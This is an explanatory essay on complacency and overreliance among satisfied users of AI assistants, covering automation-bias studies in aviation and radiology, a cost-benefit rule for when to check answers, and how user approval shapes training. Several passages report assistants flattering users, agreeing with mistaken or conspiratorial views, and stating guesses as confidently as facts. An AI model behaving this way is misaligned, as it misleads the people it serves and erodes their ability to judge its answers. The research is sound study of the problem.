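# Complacency and overreliance among satisfied users of conversational AI

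## The claim that contented users check least

Conversational AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of a passage. People ask them for facts, drafts, plans and advice. Most of the answers are right, but the wrong ones often read just like the right ones, so every user has to settle on how much to check, usually without thinking about it. Researchers who study people and machines have long used "complacency" to mean checking less than the risk of error warrants, and "overreliance" to mean accepting a wrong output. A further worry with assistants is that the people who like them best may check them least, and so miss the most errors.

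On LMArena, a public website, visitors put a question to two models and vote for the answer they prefer. Surge AI, a data-labelling company and a harsh critic of the site, describes a vote on a question about cake pans. One answer treated a 9-inch round pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, while the other gave the difference in volume correctly. The visitor voted for the wrong answer, even though the correct one was alongside it. A minute's arithmetic shows that the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so at equal depth the round pan holds a little over half as much. Surge AI attributes the vote to the wrong answer's more confident look, but this is a guess about the visitor's motives.

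The case is not isolated. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) looked through 50 real conversations and twice found a user picking the answer with the most mistakes. They also found an expert on Italian comics who kept testing a model until it made something up.

### Why wrong answers look right

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace much of the problem to how models are scored. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-five chance of guessing right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests get models that guess, and that state their guesses as confidently as everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations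 alongside this one. One is a mathematical proof that every language model must produce false output on some inputs, though the proof leaves open how rare that output can be. The other is that developers also train models on human approval, and raters like answers that agree with them, which is a source of the flattery known as sycophancy.

The text of a wrong answer also doesn't reliably show that it is wrong. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT and Perplexity AI to prepare 12 wrong answers with explanations. Only three of the explanations contained contradictory statements, so a reader looking for contradictions would have been reassured by the other nine.

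Errors seem to be getting rarer. In the older chats that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined, nine of the 12 responses that made factual claims had at least one error, usually a plausible one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that an average of 96.2% of a chatbot's claims in each conversation counted as accurate. The two figures cover different topics and units (whole responses and single claims), so the difference between them doesn't measure any improvement. In the newer study, about a quarter of conversations still had at least one claim that failed the accuracy threshold, although just over half of the failing claims were exactly at the cutoff.

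### Six terms that people run together

Satisfaction is a user's favourable judgement of an exchange or a product. Companies and researchers measure it with ratings, thumbs up and survey items. Trust is also an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines it roughly as the expectation that a system will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Checking is any effort to test an output before acting on it, whether by thinking it through or by consulting another source.

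Researchers have to separate closely related judgments, as the questionnaire in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) shows. People look at a chatbot conversation and rate their overall impression, then separately rate how much they would trust the chatbot, how accurate they think its response is, and how likely they would be to use it. After learning whether the response was correct, they rate their overall impression again. Asking for this second rating only makes sense because people can form a good impression without knowing whether the response is accurate.

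None of these four things implies another. Someone can enjoy an assistant's jokes but not trust it with a drug dose, or trust a tax program that they find slow and ugly. A person may trust an assistant to write poems but never use one because they would rather write their own. Reliance without much trust is also common. Raees and Papangelis point out that people sometimes have no choice, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that the wish to save time or effort pushes people towards relying on a system whatever they think of it. People may also check work whether or not they like, trust or rely on its source. A newspaper editor who trusts a good reporter still sends the story to a fact-checker, because a printed error can have serious consequences.

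Reliance and checking are perhaps the easiest pair to confuse. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, imagine two people writing with ChatGPT. One skims the reply and pastes all of it, while the other reads it through and pastes only the sentences that suit the task. Both rely on ChatGPT, and a log that recorded only whether each had pasted something would show no difference between them.

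The remaining two terms depend on whether the output was right, which the user may never learn. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. If two people each paste in an answer without reading it, only the one whose answer was wrong has overrelied. Someone who spends an hour checking an answer and still misses a subtle mistake has also overrelied. Overreliance is therefore not the same as laziness, and a low count of it may only mean that the assistant was usually right.

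Ibrahim and colleagues use "overreliance" more broadly, to include handing over decisions that people should make themselves. This broader sense matters for advice about careers or relationships, where there is no set of correct answers to check against, but such cases are much harder to count.

### The four possible outcomes

If an output is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts or rejects it, there are four outcomes. Two imaginary users, Ana and Ben, each ask the same assistant the same 100 questions, and it gets 90 right and 10 wrong. Ana is delighted with the assistant and accepts every answer, while Ben is wary and checks many of them, sometimes poorly.

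| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output right (90) | Correct adherence: Ana 90, Ben 84 | Underreliance: Ana 0, Ben 6 |
| Output wrong (10) | Overreliance: Ana 10, Ben 4 | Corrective override: Ana 0, Ben 6 |

Adding the two cells where the user did the right thing (correct adherence and corrective override) gives Ana and Ben the same total, 90 out of 100. Yet Ana accepted every one of the assistant's errors, while Ben accepted 40% of them but also rejected six of its 90 good answers, about 7%. A single score for "appropriate reliance" cannot distinguish the two, and the better the assistant, the more such a score favours people who accept whatever it says. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which sorts decisions into the same four cells, makes this point about an AI that was right on 75% of trials, where following the AI more often raises the total even if people get no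 better at telling good advice from bad.

Whether Ana or Ben did better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that overreliance is the worse failure, using the example of a community health worker. If she rejects a correct answer, she falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, but if she acts on an incorrect one, she may give the wrong dose. If accepting an error counts as five units of harm and rejecting a correct answer counts as one, Ana's total is 50 and Ben's is 26.

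But that argument needs a sound fallback, and people at home often have none. In one scenario from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), two participants typed very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. For a real patient told to seek emergency care, the dangerous mistake would be to reject that advice. If the penalties are reversed, so that rejecting a true answer counts as five, Ana does far better than Ben, with a total penalty of 10 against 34. Neither calculation includes the time Ben spent.

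A finer version of the table also records what the user thought beforehand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses such a scheme, in which overreliance occurs only when the user starts with the right answer, gets wrong advice and switches. A user who starts with a wrong answer, gets correct advice and doesn't switch shows "incorrect self-reliance". This isolates the harm the advice did, which is useful in an experiment, but it fits everyday use of assistants less well because people mostly ask before they have an answer of their own. If the visitor with the cake pans had no opinion about them beforehand, the finer scheme cannot classify that vote, while the plain table counts it as overreliance if the visitor went on to use the answer.

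### The claim in five premises

The worry about contented users sounds like one claim, but it needs five, and each could be false on its own.

1. Satisfaction comes partly from things other than accuracy. Ratings that move when an experimenter changes only an answer's length, tone or agreeableness would confirm this, and ratings that follow accuracy alone would refute it.
2. Satisfied users check less. The premise holds if, with the same assistant and the same task, people who are more pleased open fewer sources and run fewer searches, and it fails if they check as much as everyone else or more.
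3. Less checking lets more errors through. Experimenters can test this by planting errors and getting a random half of the users to check more: that half should catch more of them, and if it does not, the premise is wrong.
4. People do not notice the errors that got through, so their satisfaction survives. Ratings and confidence that stay as high after an accepted error as after a correct answer would support this, whereas a drop before anyone has pointed the error out would count against it.
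5. Over time the ability to check and the habit of reflection weaken. The evidence to look for is a decline, over months of use, in how well people work and judge without the assistant, compared with similar people who did not use one, and a level performance would refute the premise.

A little algebra shows how the middle of the chain works. Let *E* be the number of wrong answers a person receives, *c* the share of those that they check, and *d* the chance that a check exposes the error. Then the number of errors that get through is

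*E* × (1 − *c* × *d*).

Suppose 10 answers are wrong and a check catches an error half the time. A contented user who checks 30% of the wrong answers accepts 8.5 of them on average, while a less contented user who checks 60% accepts 7. Doubling the checking reduces accepted errors only modestly because the checks are poor. If checks never caught errors, satisfied users could check far less than others and be no worse off.

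*E* can also differ between users, which is probably the most serious difficulty for the claim as people usually state it. Many users may be satisfied because their assistant is good or because they ask it easy things. If a satisfied user gets 4 wrong answers and a dissatisfied user gets 10, with everything else unchanged, the satisfied user misses 3.4 errors and the dissatisfied user misses 7. The satisfied user checks less but still misses fewer errors, so a survey finding that satisfied users check less does not by itself show a problem.

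The direction of causation is also unclear. Enjoying an assistant might make people less careful, or people who dislike checking might enjoy the assistant more because they skip the tedious part and never see the errors that would have annoyed them. An experiment that varies how pleasant an assistant is while holding its accuracy constant can distinguish these explanations, which a correlation alone cannot do.

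Whether users stay satisfied after an error depends a good deal on whether they notice its consequences. In August 2026, TechRadar reported in *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* that a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, China, destroyed 24.7 acres of sesame seedlings by following a chatbot's advice on weeds and pests without verifying it. That damage was hard to overlook, but most answers are never tested this way. Someone who accepts a wrong date in an essay or a skewed summary of a contract may never find out. Some users are even grateful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes users who took up conspiracy theories in conversation with an assistant and told it "you've opened my eyes".

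Unlike the other premises, the one about skills could make the rest worse. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a possible loop in which people who leave their thinking to an AI lose skill and motivation, and become less able to judge when the AI deserves trust. In the formula, this lowers *d*. If the contented user's checks expose one error in four instead of one in two, the errors that get through rise from 8.5 to 9.25 out of 10, even if that person checks just as often.

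## Complacency, and how much checking is enough

If complacency is checking too little, some amount of checking must be enough. The researchers who first measured complacency counted missed failures but did not work out what that amount was. This matters for satisfied users of assistants, some of whom may check little because their situation requires little checking.

### Cockpits and control rooms

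The term "complacency" comes from aviation, where investigators applied it to pilots and air traffic controllers who assumed all was well and did not check their systems when an accident was about to happen. NASA's aviation incident reporting system defines it as self-satisfaction that can lead to a lapse in vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in order. The satisfaction is with the state of the aircraft, so a pilot who dislikes the autopilot can still be complacent about it.

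Automation can also hide problems that people are supposed to notice. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines jet lost power, and the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. When they switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled to the right and descended steeply. Operators in power stations and chemical plants also watch automatic controllers for rare failures. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that this arrangement leaves them with less practice at the work they may have to take over.

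Accident reports can't settle whether automation caused the inattention, since nobody knows what the same crew would have noticed without it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this in the laboratory. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep the aircraft on track by hand and manage its fuel, while an automatic routine watched the other systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

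After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the constant routines were constantly poor, so the difference reflects steady reliability, not just high reliability. When people only had to monitor the automation, without also flying an aircraft, the difference disappeared and they caught failures very efficiently whatever the pattern of reliability.

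The effect does not appear in every set-up. An earlier simulation of air traffic control did not support the researchers' expectation that people would detect conflicts between aircraft less efficiently when a fallible computer aid was helping them.

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the existing research and explained complacency as a matter of attention. A person with several things to do tends to take attention away from the automated task, because it seems to run without help. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the person gives it a little less attention the next time. Researchers call this "learned carelessness". On this account, a complacent operator need not be lazy or even especially trusting. The review found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and neither practice nor training easily removed it.

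Parasuraman and Manzey group automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's suggestions too much weight, with complacency. It produces two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the machine fails to flag a problem and the person doesn't notice it either. In a commission error, the machine gives a wrong instruction and the person follows it. In one experiment they describe, every pilot who received a false automatic alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would never do this on such an alert alone. Users of an assistant can make both mistakes. Someone who reads an AI summary of a lease makes an omission error if they never learn that it left out the penalty clause, and a commission error if they pay a penalty that the summary invented.

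### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known figures on commission errors come from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard breast imaging scale, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

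| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years of practice on average. They resisted the AI's wrong suggestions better than less experienced radiologists did, but still got more than half of those cases wrong.

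The researchers chose the suggestions behind these numbers, without using a working AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. The study also compared images with right suggestions to images with wrong ones. Nobody read the images without suggestions, so the 60-point fall among inexperienced radiologists combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice.

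The system's first ten suggestions were all correct. An aid that is wrong 30% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028), so the radiologists had seen fairly good evidence that the system was better than it turned out to be. Some of the apparent bias in the table may therefore be sensible learning from a misleading sample.

Other experiments with scans have found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk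 Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, doctors in training chose the right next step for a breast-imaging case 84.0% of the time when a language model's estimate was right and 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell among early-stage trainees but held steady among advanced ones. Wrong advice does mislead people, but how much depends heavily on the set-up, and the evidence is mixed on whether long experience protects them.

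*Automation bias in action* is a better test of omission errors because it used a commercial product and compared readers' performance with and without it. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the prompts. The researchers deliberately included many AI mistakes in the test set, so we can't infer how often this happens in a clinic. But the result does show that when the AI fails to flag a cancer, experienced readers can miss it even though they could find it on their own.

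Machines are not the only cause of this problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled for some as from an AI system and for others as from a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under either label.

### What a missed error proves

In "Attention and Complacency" (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers had been inferring complacency from missed failures. An operator with many things to watch can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To prove complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often than that.

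Suppose a fault light on a dependable pump stays on for ten seconds, and the best schedule, given everything else in the control room, is a quick glance at the pump every minute. An operator who follows that schedule exactly will miss five faults in six. This is very poor monitoring by the usual measure, but any extra glance at the pump would take attention from something that needed it more.

The same reasoning weakens the 1993 result as evidence of a fault in the participants. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard for flight simulations of this type. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and calculates which has the lowest. When applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others,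 as complacent operators would. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency ought to grow as people get used to a system. The model also implied that the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. That result is surprising, and it depends on how the model sets penalties in one set of tasks, so it would be rash to apply it to a person reading an assistant's answers.

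The objection applies to the mammogram experiment too. Dratsch and colleagues measured the radiologists' accuracy, not how thoroughly they examined each image. A radiologist may have studied an image for a long time, felt unsure, and deferred to the machine, which could be automation bias but is hardly a failure to look.

More recent work on AI in the office mostly lacks such a standard. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking* (2026), define "AI complacency" as an employee's tendency to intentionally neglect validating AI output, even when it contains errors. The definition applies whether or not validating would have been worth the effort. It covers someone who skips a half-hour check on a trivial summary from a very reliable tool, as well as someone who doesn't glance at the dose on a prescription.

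Le and Kunz's six experiments, with 1,370 participants in all, show both the usefulness and the limits of the idea. In one, people played employees of a marketing agency and approved or rejected four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts matched the client's brief. Another falsely said that the shop was open around the clock, and the last promised free shipping on all orders when the brief set a minimum of $50. Le and Kunz told half the participants to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told the rest that a basic check would do and that no manager would look at their decisions. People who felt less accountable scored higher on a questionnaire measure of complacency. Each extra point on that measure was associated with about 75% higher odds of approving the false opening hours and 60% higher odds of approving the false shipping offer, but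 had no clear relation to approving the two correct posts. So the less complacent participants were better at telling false posts from correct ones, rather than simply rejecting more posts.

Participants do seem to have been complacent in this task, since the right answers were in the brief and comparing them took seconds. But Le and Kunz treat approving a wrong post as a sign of deliberate neglect, and a participant could have compared the post with the brief and missed the difference. Another of their experiments, about a refund request in which the AI had failed to mention a missing charger, fits the older account of attention. Low accountability was clearly linked to complacency only when the task was both complicated and one of several urgent jobs.

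### A rule for when to check

An exact optimum for a control room takes a model of every dial. For a single answer from an assistant, a much simpler calculation gives a usable standard. It needs five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong;
- *d*, the chance that a check fixes a wrong answer;
- *f*, the chance that a check spoils a right answer, for example because the user trusts an outdated website over a correct reply;
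- *L*, the loss from ending up with a wrong answer;
- *c*, the cost of the check, in the same units as *L*.

A user who accepts the answer unchecked can expect to lose *p* × *L*. A user who checks ends up with a wrong answer in two ways. Either the answer was wrong and the check failed to fix it, which has probability *p* × (1 − *d*), or the answer was right and the check spoiled it, which has probability (1 − *p*) × *f*. The expected loss is the sum of those two probabilities times *L*, plus the cost *c* of checking. Subtracting this from *p* × *L* gives the net benefit of a check, and the check is worth making when that is above zero, that is, when

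[*p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *f*] × *L* > *c*.

The first term in the brackets is the chance of repairing an error, and the second is the chance of creating one.

Suppose an office worker uses an assistant to find figures for a report. A wrong figure left in the report would take 500 minutes to fix, and a check takes 5 minutes. The check corrects a wrong figure 60% of the time and spoils a right one 1% of the time, so *d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.01, *L* = 500 and *c* = 5. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, the left-hand side is (0.06 − 0.009) × 500, or 25.5 minutes. That is well above 5, so the worker should check. If the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, the left-hand side is (0.012 − 0.0098) × 500, or 1.1 minutes. The check would take longer than the time it saves on average, so the worker should accept the figure.

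The same formula gives the error rate at which checking just breaks even:

*p* = (*c*/*L* + *f*) / (*d* + *f*).

For the office worker this comes to 3.3%. The break-even rate moves a good deal when one of the other quantities changes.

| Change from the office example | Error rate above which a check pays |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3% |
| A wrong answer costs 50 minutes | 18.0% |
| A wrong answer costs 5,000 minutes | 1.8% |
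| The check takes 1 minute | 2.0% |
| The check repairs only 25% of errors | 7.7% |
| The check never spoils a right answer | 1.7% |

Two of these results conflict with common advice. First, raising the stakes tenfold, from 500 minutes to 5,000, lowers the break-even rate only from 3.3% to 1.8%, and no increase in the stakes lowers it below 1.6%. At very low error rates, this user's check spoils more answers than it repairs, so checking does more harm as the stakes rise. The user then needs a better check, such as a primary source or a specialist. Second, people who check badly have less reason to check. A user whose checks repair only a quarter of errors can reasonably accept answers that a more skilled colleague ought to test, though the user will also end up with more errors.

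Ben, the warier of the two imaginary users, caught six errors by checking but also rejected six right answers. If each of those rejections left him with a wrong answer, and every wrong answer does equal harm, his checking took time and gained him nothing. With the five-to-one weighting against accepted errors, his checks save 24 units of harm compared with Ana's accepting everything, and they are worth making as long as their total burden is less than that. The formula above assumes equal harm, so where the two kinds of mistake differ in harm, each term in the brackets needs its own loss.

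Actual error rates can be close to the break-even point for checking. The average accuracy in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* would make *p* about 3.8% for a single claim. With the office worker's numbers, a check would then save 6.6 minutes on average and take 5, which is barely worthwhile. For someone who needs every claim in a conversation to be right, *p* is closer to 25%, roughly the share of conversations with at least one failing claim, and the case for checking is strong.

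### What the formula leaves out

The person who decides whether to check is often not the one who bears the loss from an error. Suppose that the office worker bears only a tenth of the 500-minute loss and colleagues bear the rest. At an error rate of 10%, checking saves the worker 2.55 minutes on average, less than the 5 minutes the check takes, but it saves the whole office 25.5 minutes. A worker who considers only their own time will therefore skip a check that would save the office time overall. Le and Kunz mention a university teacher who failed an entire class because an AI tool had wrongly flagged the students' work as machine-written. Checking would have taken the teacher some time, but the students bore most of the loss.

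The formula gives one way to interpret Le and Kunz's findings on accountability. An employee who must answer for a mistake bears more of its consequences, which raises *L* in the employee's own decision. In their experiments, making people answerable for results weakened the link between complacency and willingness to accept false output, compared with making them answerable for following the right procedure. The formula predicts this, because someone can follow a procedure faithfully and still pass on the error. However, the participants were only imagining their jobs and had nothing to lose.

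*d* is also lower when the check tends to fail for the same reasons as the answer. If a user asks a second assistant that learned from much the same text, it may repeat the first one's mistake. Suppose that this halves *d*, from 0.6 to 0.3, and that the first assistant is wrong 5% of the time. The gain from a check falls from 10.25 minutes to 2.75, and the check is no longer worthwhile, though the user may well feel reassured when the two assistants agree. A person's own knowledge can fail in the same way, when the assistant repeats a popular misconception that the user already holds.

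A check can also be worth more than the formula gives when errors are correlated. If 20 figures in a report depend on one exchange rate, an error in that rate makes all of them wrong. A 5-minute check of the rate protects them all, so the relevant loss may be closer to 10,000 minutes than to 500. Users who can't check everything would do well to start with the figures that others depend on.

The hardest quantity to supply is *p*. People often guess it poorly, and sometimes they underrate the aid, which is the opposite of what worries about complacency would suggest. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, review experiments in which people underestimated the reliability of imperfect aids, perhaps because they expected perfection and gave too much weight to each failure. In one experiment, researchers gave everyone an aid that was 75% reliable,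 but told some participants it was 60% reliable, some 75% and some 90%. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, and those told 90% came closest to the truth.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiments, in which students sorted shapes using aids of different quality. An aid's reliability affected how well students did when each aid had a separate session, but it had less effect when the researchers mixed the aids at random. An assistant is more like the mixed case. It may be excellent on French grammar and poor on local parking rules, but it answers questions about both in the same window and tone. A user's overall impression of its accuracy is therefore a poor guide to *p* for the next question.

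For a single decision, the formula uses only the average value of *p*, so a user who thinks the error rate is equally likely to be 2% or 10% should act as if it were 6%. The office worker would then check. Over many decisions, checking has a further benefit that the formula omits, which is that it teaches the user about *p*. Suppose this worker makes 30 checks and finds no errors. Setting false alarms aside, that outcome has a probability of about 70% if the true error rate is 2% and about 16% if it is 10%. The evidence now favours the lower rate by more than four to one, so the worker has good grounds for checking less. A user who never checks can't learn this way and may be relying on an impression from months ago or from a different subject.

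The formula also compares only two options, accepting an answer and checking it. With an error rate of 10%, the office worker can expect to lose 50 minutes per figure by accepting the answer and 29.5 minutes by checking it, including the time for the check. Looking the figure up directly is better than either option if it takes 20 minutes and is practically free of error.

### When a contented user may leave an answer unchecked

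A satisfied user who doesn't check an answer is being reasonable when the expected benefit of checking, to everyone an error could affect, is smaller than the time and effort it would take. Such a user isn't complacent, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. Plenty of everyday use meets this standard. Someone who asks for a buttermilk substitute in a pancake recipe risks only a disappointing breakfast, which doesn't justify an hour of research. A programmer who will run a full set of tests anyway has little reason to read every line of a throwaway script first, because the tests will check it with little effort.

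A person who spends ten minutes confirming each of an assistant's film recommendations is checking too much, by the same test under which a nurse who accepts an unverified dose to save one minute is checking too little.

Whether a user's satisfaction is a reason to check less depends on where it came from. A cook who has made forty of an assistant's recipes and eaten the results has some evidence that its recipes are rarely wrong. A taxpayer who has received forty courteous explanations of the tax code and has not yet heard from the tax office has almost no evidence of their accuracy, but may be just as satisfied as the cook and just as inclined to accept the next answer.

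## What user satisfaction measures

A cook who has made forty good meals with an assistant's help and a taxpayer who has received forty courteous explanations might both give their assistant five stars, but the ratings alone wouldn't show which was well founded. Ratings would be a fair guide to accuracy if right answers usually pleased people and wrong ones usually didn't. The first premise of the concern about satisfied users is that satisfaction comes partly from other things, such as speed and agreement. If so, this affects assistants as well as users, because developers train assistants on what people approve of.

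### How companies and researchers collect it

The simplest measure is the thumbs up or thumbs down that a user can click during a chat. Users rate only when they feel like it, so the ratings over-represent the kinds of conversation that prompt a click. Sharma and colleagues, who studied a large set of these ratings from Claude users, point out that the mix can change as an assistant improves, with fewer ratings prompted by obvious failures and a larger share coming from other kinds of conversation.

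A pairwise preference shows which of two answers to the same question a person prefers, but not whether either answer is good. Companies also run A/B tests, in which they give different versions of a product to different users and compare the reactions. Researchers more often use surveys. A typical item asks people how much they agree, on a five-point scale, that they were satisfied with the conversation. Microsoft, writing about its Copilot assistant, also describes implicit feedback, which people give without filling in a rating. Typing "thanks, that worked" is one example, and asking the same question again in different words may be another.

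Users usually give satisfaction feedback during or soon after the exchange, when they know how the answer reads but often don't know how it turned out. A survey question about accuracy measures only what the user believes about accuracy. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on AI advisers, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude that neither satisfaction nor self-reported confidence is an adequate proxy for appropriate reliance. They recommend looking at what people do, such as consulting a source or revising an answer.

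### How approval becomes training

Developers have commonly turned human approval into behaviour in four steps.

1. They train a language model on a huge amount of text.
2. They collect people's judgments of its answers, often as choices between two answers to the same prompt.
3. They train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices. It gives any answer a score.
4. They adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores.

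In a common version of the third step, if two answers have scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)).

Suppose a user states a mistaken view, and an answer that agrees with it scores 0.2 higher than one that corrects it. The formula then predicts that people will choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, which is only a slight preference.

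The fourth step can turn this into a strong habit, even if no rater wanted flattery very much. Developers usually reward high scores but penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If *β* is the weight on that penalty, fully optimised training multiplies the odds of giving the first answer instead of the second by e^((*s*₁ − *s*₂)/*β*). With *β* at 0.1, a difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so a model that began by giving each answer half the time would end up giving the agreeable one 88% of the time.

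Real training is more complicated than this. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also train on synthetic examples generated from written rules for how an assistant should behave, though human feedback still has a central role.

### Search that feels better

Researchers can compare satisfaction with accuracy directly when questions have definite answers. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. Each of five tasks offered two SUVs, and the right choice was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Participants were randomly assigned to use either a search tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or an ordinary search engine. The fifth pair was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, which the researchers chose because the model tended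 to report its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

| | Tool built on GPT-3.5 | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Correct on the first four tasks | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Correct on the fifth task | 47% | 93% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 4.41 | 3.10 |

The small gap on the first four tasks could easily be due to chance. On the fifth, about half of the people using the language model chose the wrong car, but at the end the language model group still rated their experience far higher than the search engine group rated theirs.

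Across all five tasks in Spatharioti and colleagues' study, the language model's users got about 86% right, against 92% for the search group, and saved roughly nine minutes. Many people would accept less accuracy to save time when choosing between two cars, and that isn't necessarily foolish. The reliability ratings are harder to defend. The two groups rated the reliability of their results almost identically, so the people who had just received bad figures apparently didn't know it.

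A second experiment, with 120 people, supports the same conclusion. Everyone used a language model, this time the older GPT-3, but for some participants the tool coloured the numbers according to the model's confidence in them. On the task where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of people without colours chose correctly. Marking low-confidence numbers in red raised this to 53%, and also marking high-confidence ones in green raised it to 58%. The average rating of the experience was 4.2 without colours, 3.9 with red alone and 3.7 with both. The differences in rating were not statistically significant, but there is no sign that people liked the tool more when it helped them choose correctly.

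These models are long out of date, and the researchers set up the hard tasks to produce errors, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current assistant misleads shoppers, but better evidence about the ratings.

*How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared Bing Chat, an early assistant that answered with citations, with ordinary Bing search. Participants worked on three types of task, and the researchers recorded their clicks, rewritten queries, and ratings of satisfaction, credibility and success. According to the summary in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), satisfaction was significantly higher with Bing Chat across all 24 tasks. Participants also clicked less and took less time, and this reduced effort is a good reason to be satisfied. But they felt more successful even though they performed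 no better.

### An assistant that holds its ground

Search tools differ in speed, layout and much else, so a test of agreeableness would ideally keep the same model and change only its manner. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) came fairly close, using written instructions to give one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, different personas. The objective persona was to put accuracy first, point out bad reasoning and keep its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The soft-sycophantic persona was to affirm the user before gently raising any concern, and the hard-sycophantic persona was never to say that the user was wrong. The baseline had no added instructions.

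On ordinary test questions, the personas were almost equally accurate, at 53% to 54%. Their accuracy diverged when Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong or alternative answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. By the end, the objective persona was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic persona 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic one 8.7%.

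They then randomly assigned 200 people to a persona. Each person discussed three proposals with it: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective persona averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the baseline averaged 4.41 and 4.26. The objective persona scored significantly lower than every other persona on satisfaction and on whether it had treated the user's view respectfully. People also ended 13.9% of discussions with it less sure of their opinion, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. That may have annoyed them, though on a disputed question it could also be a sign of a useful conversation.

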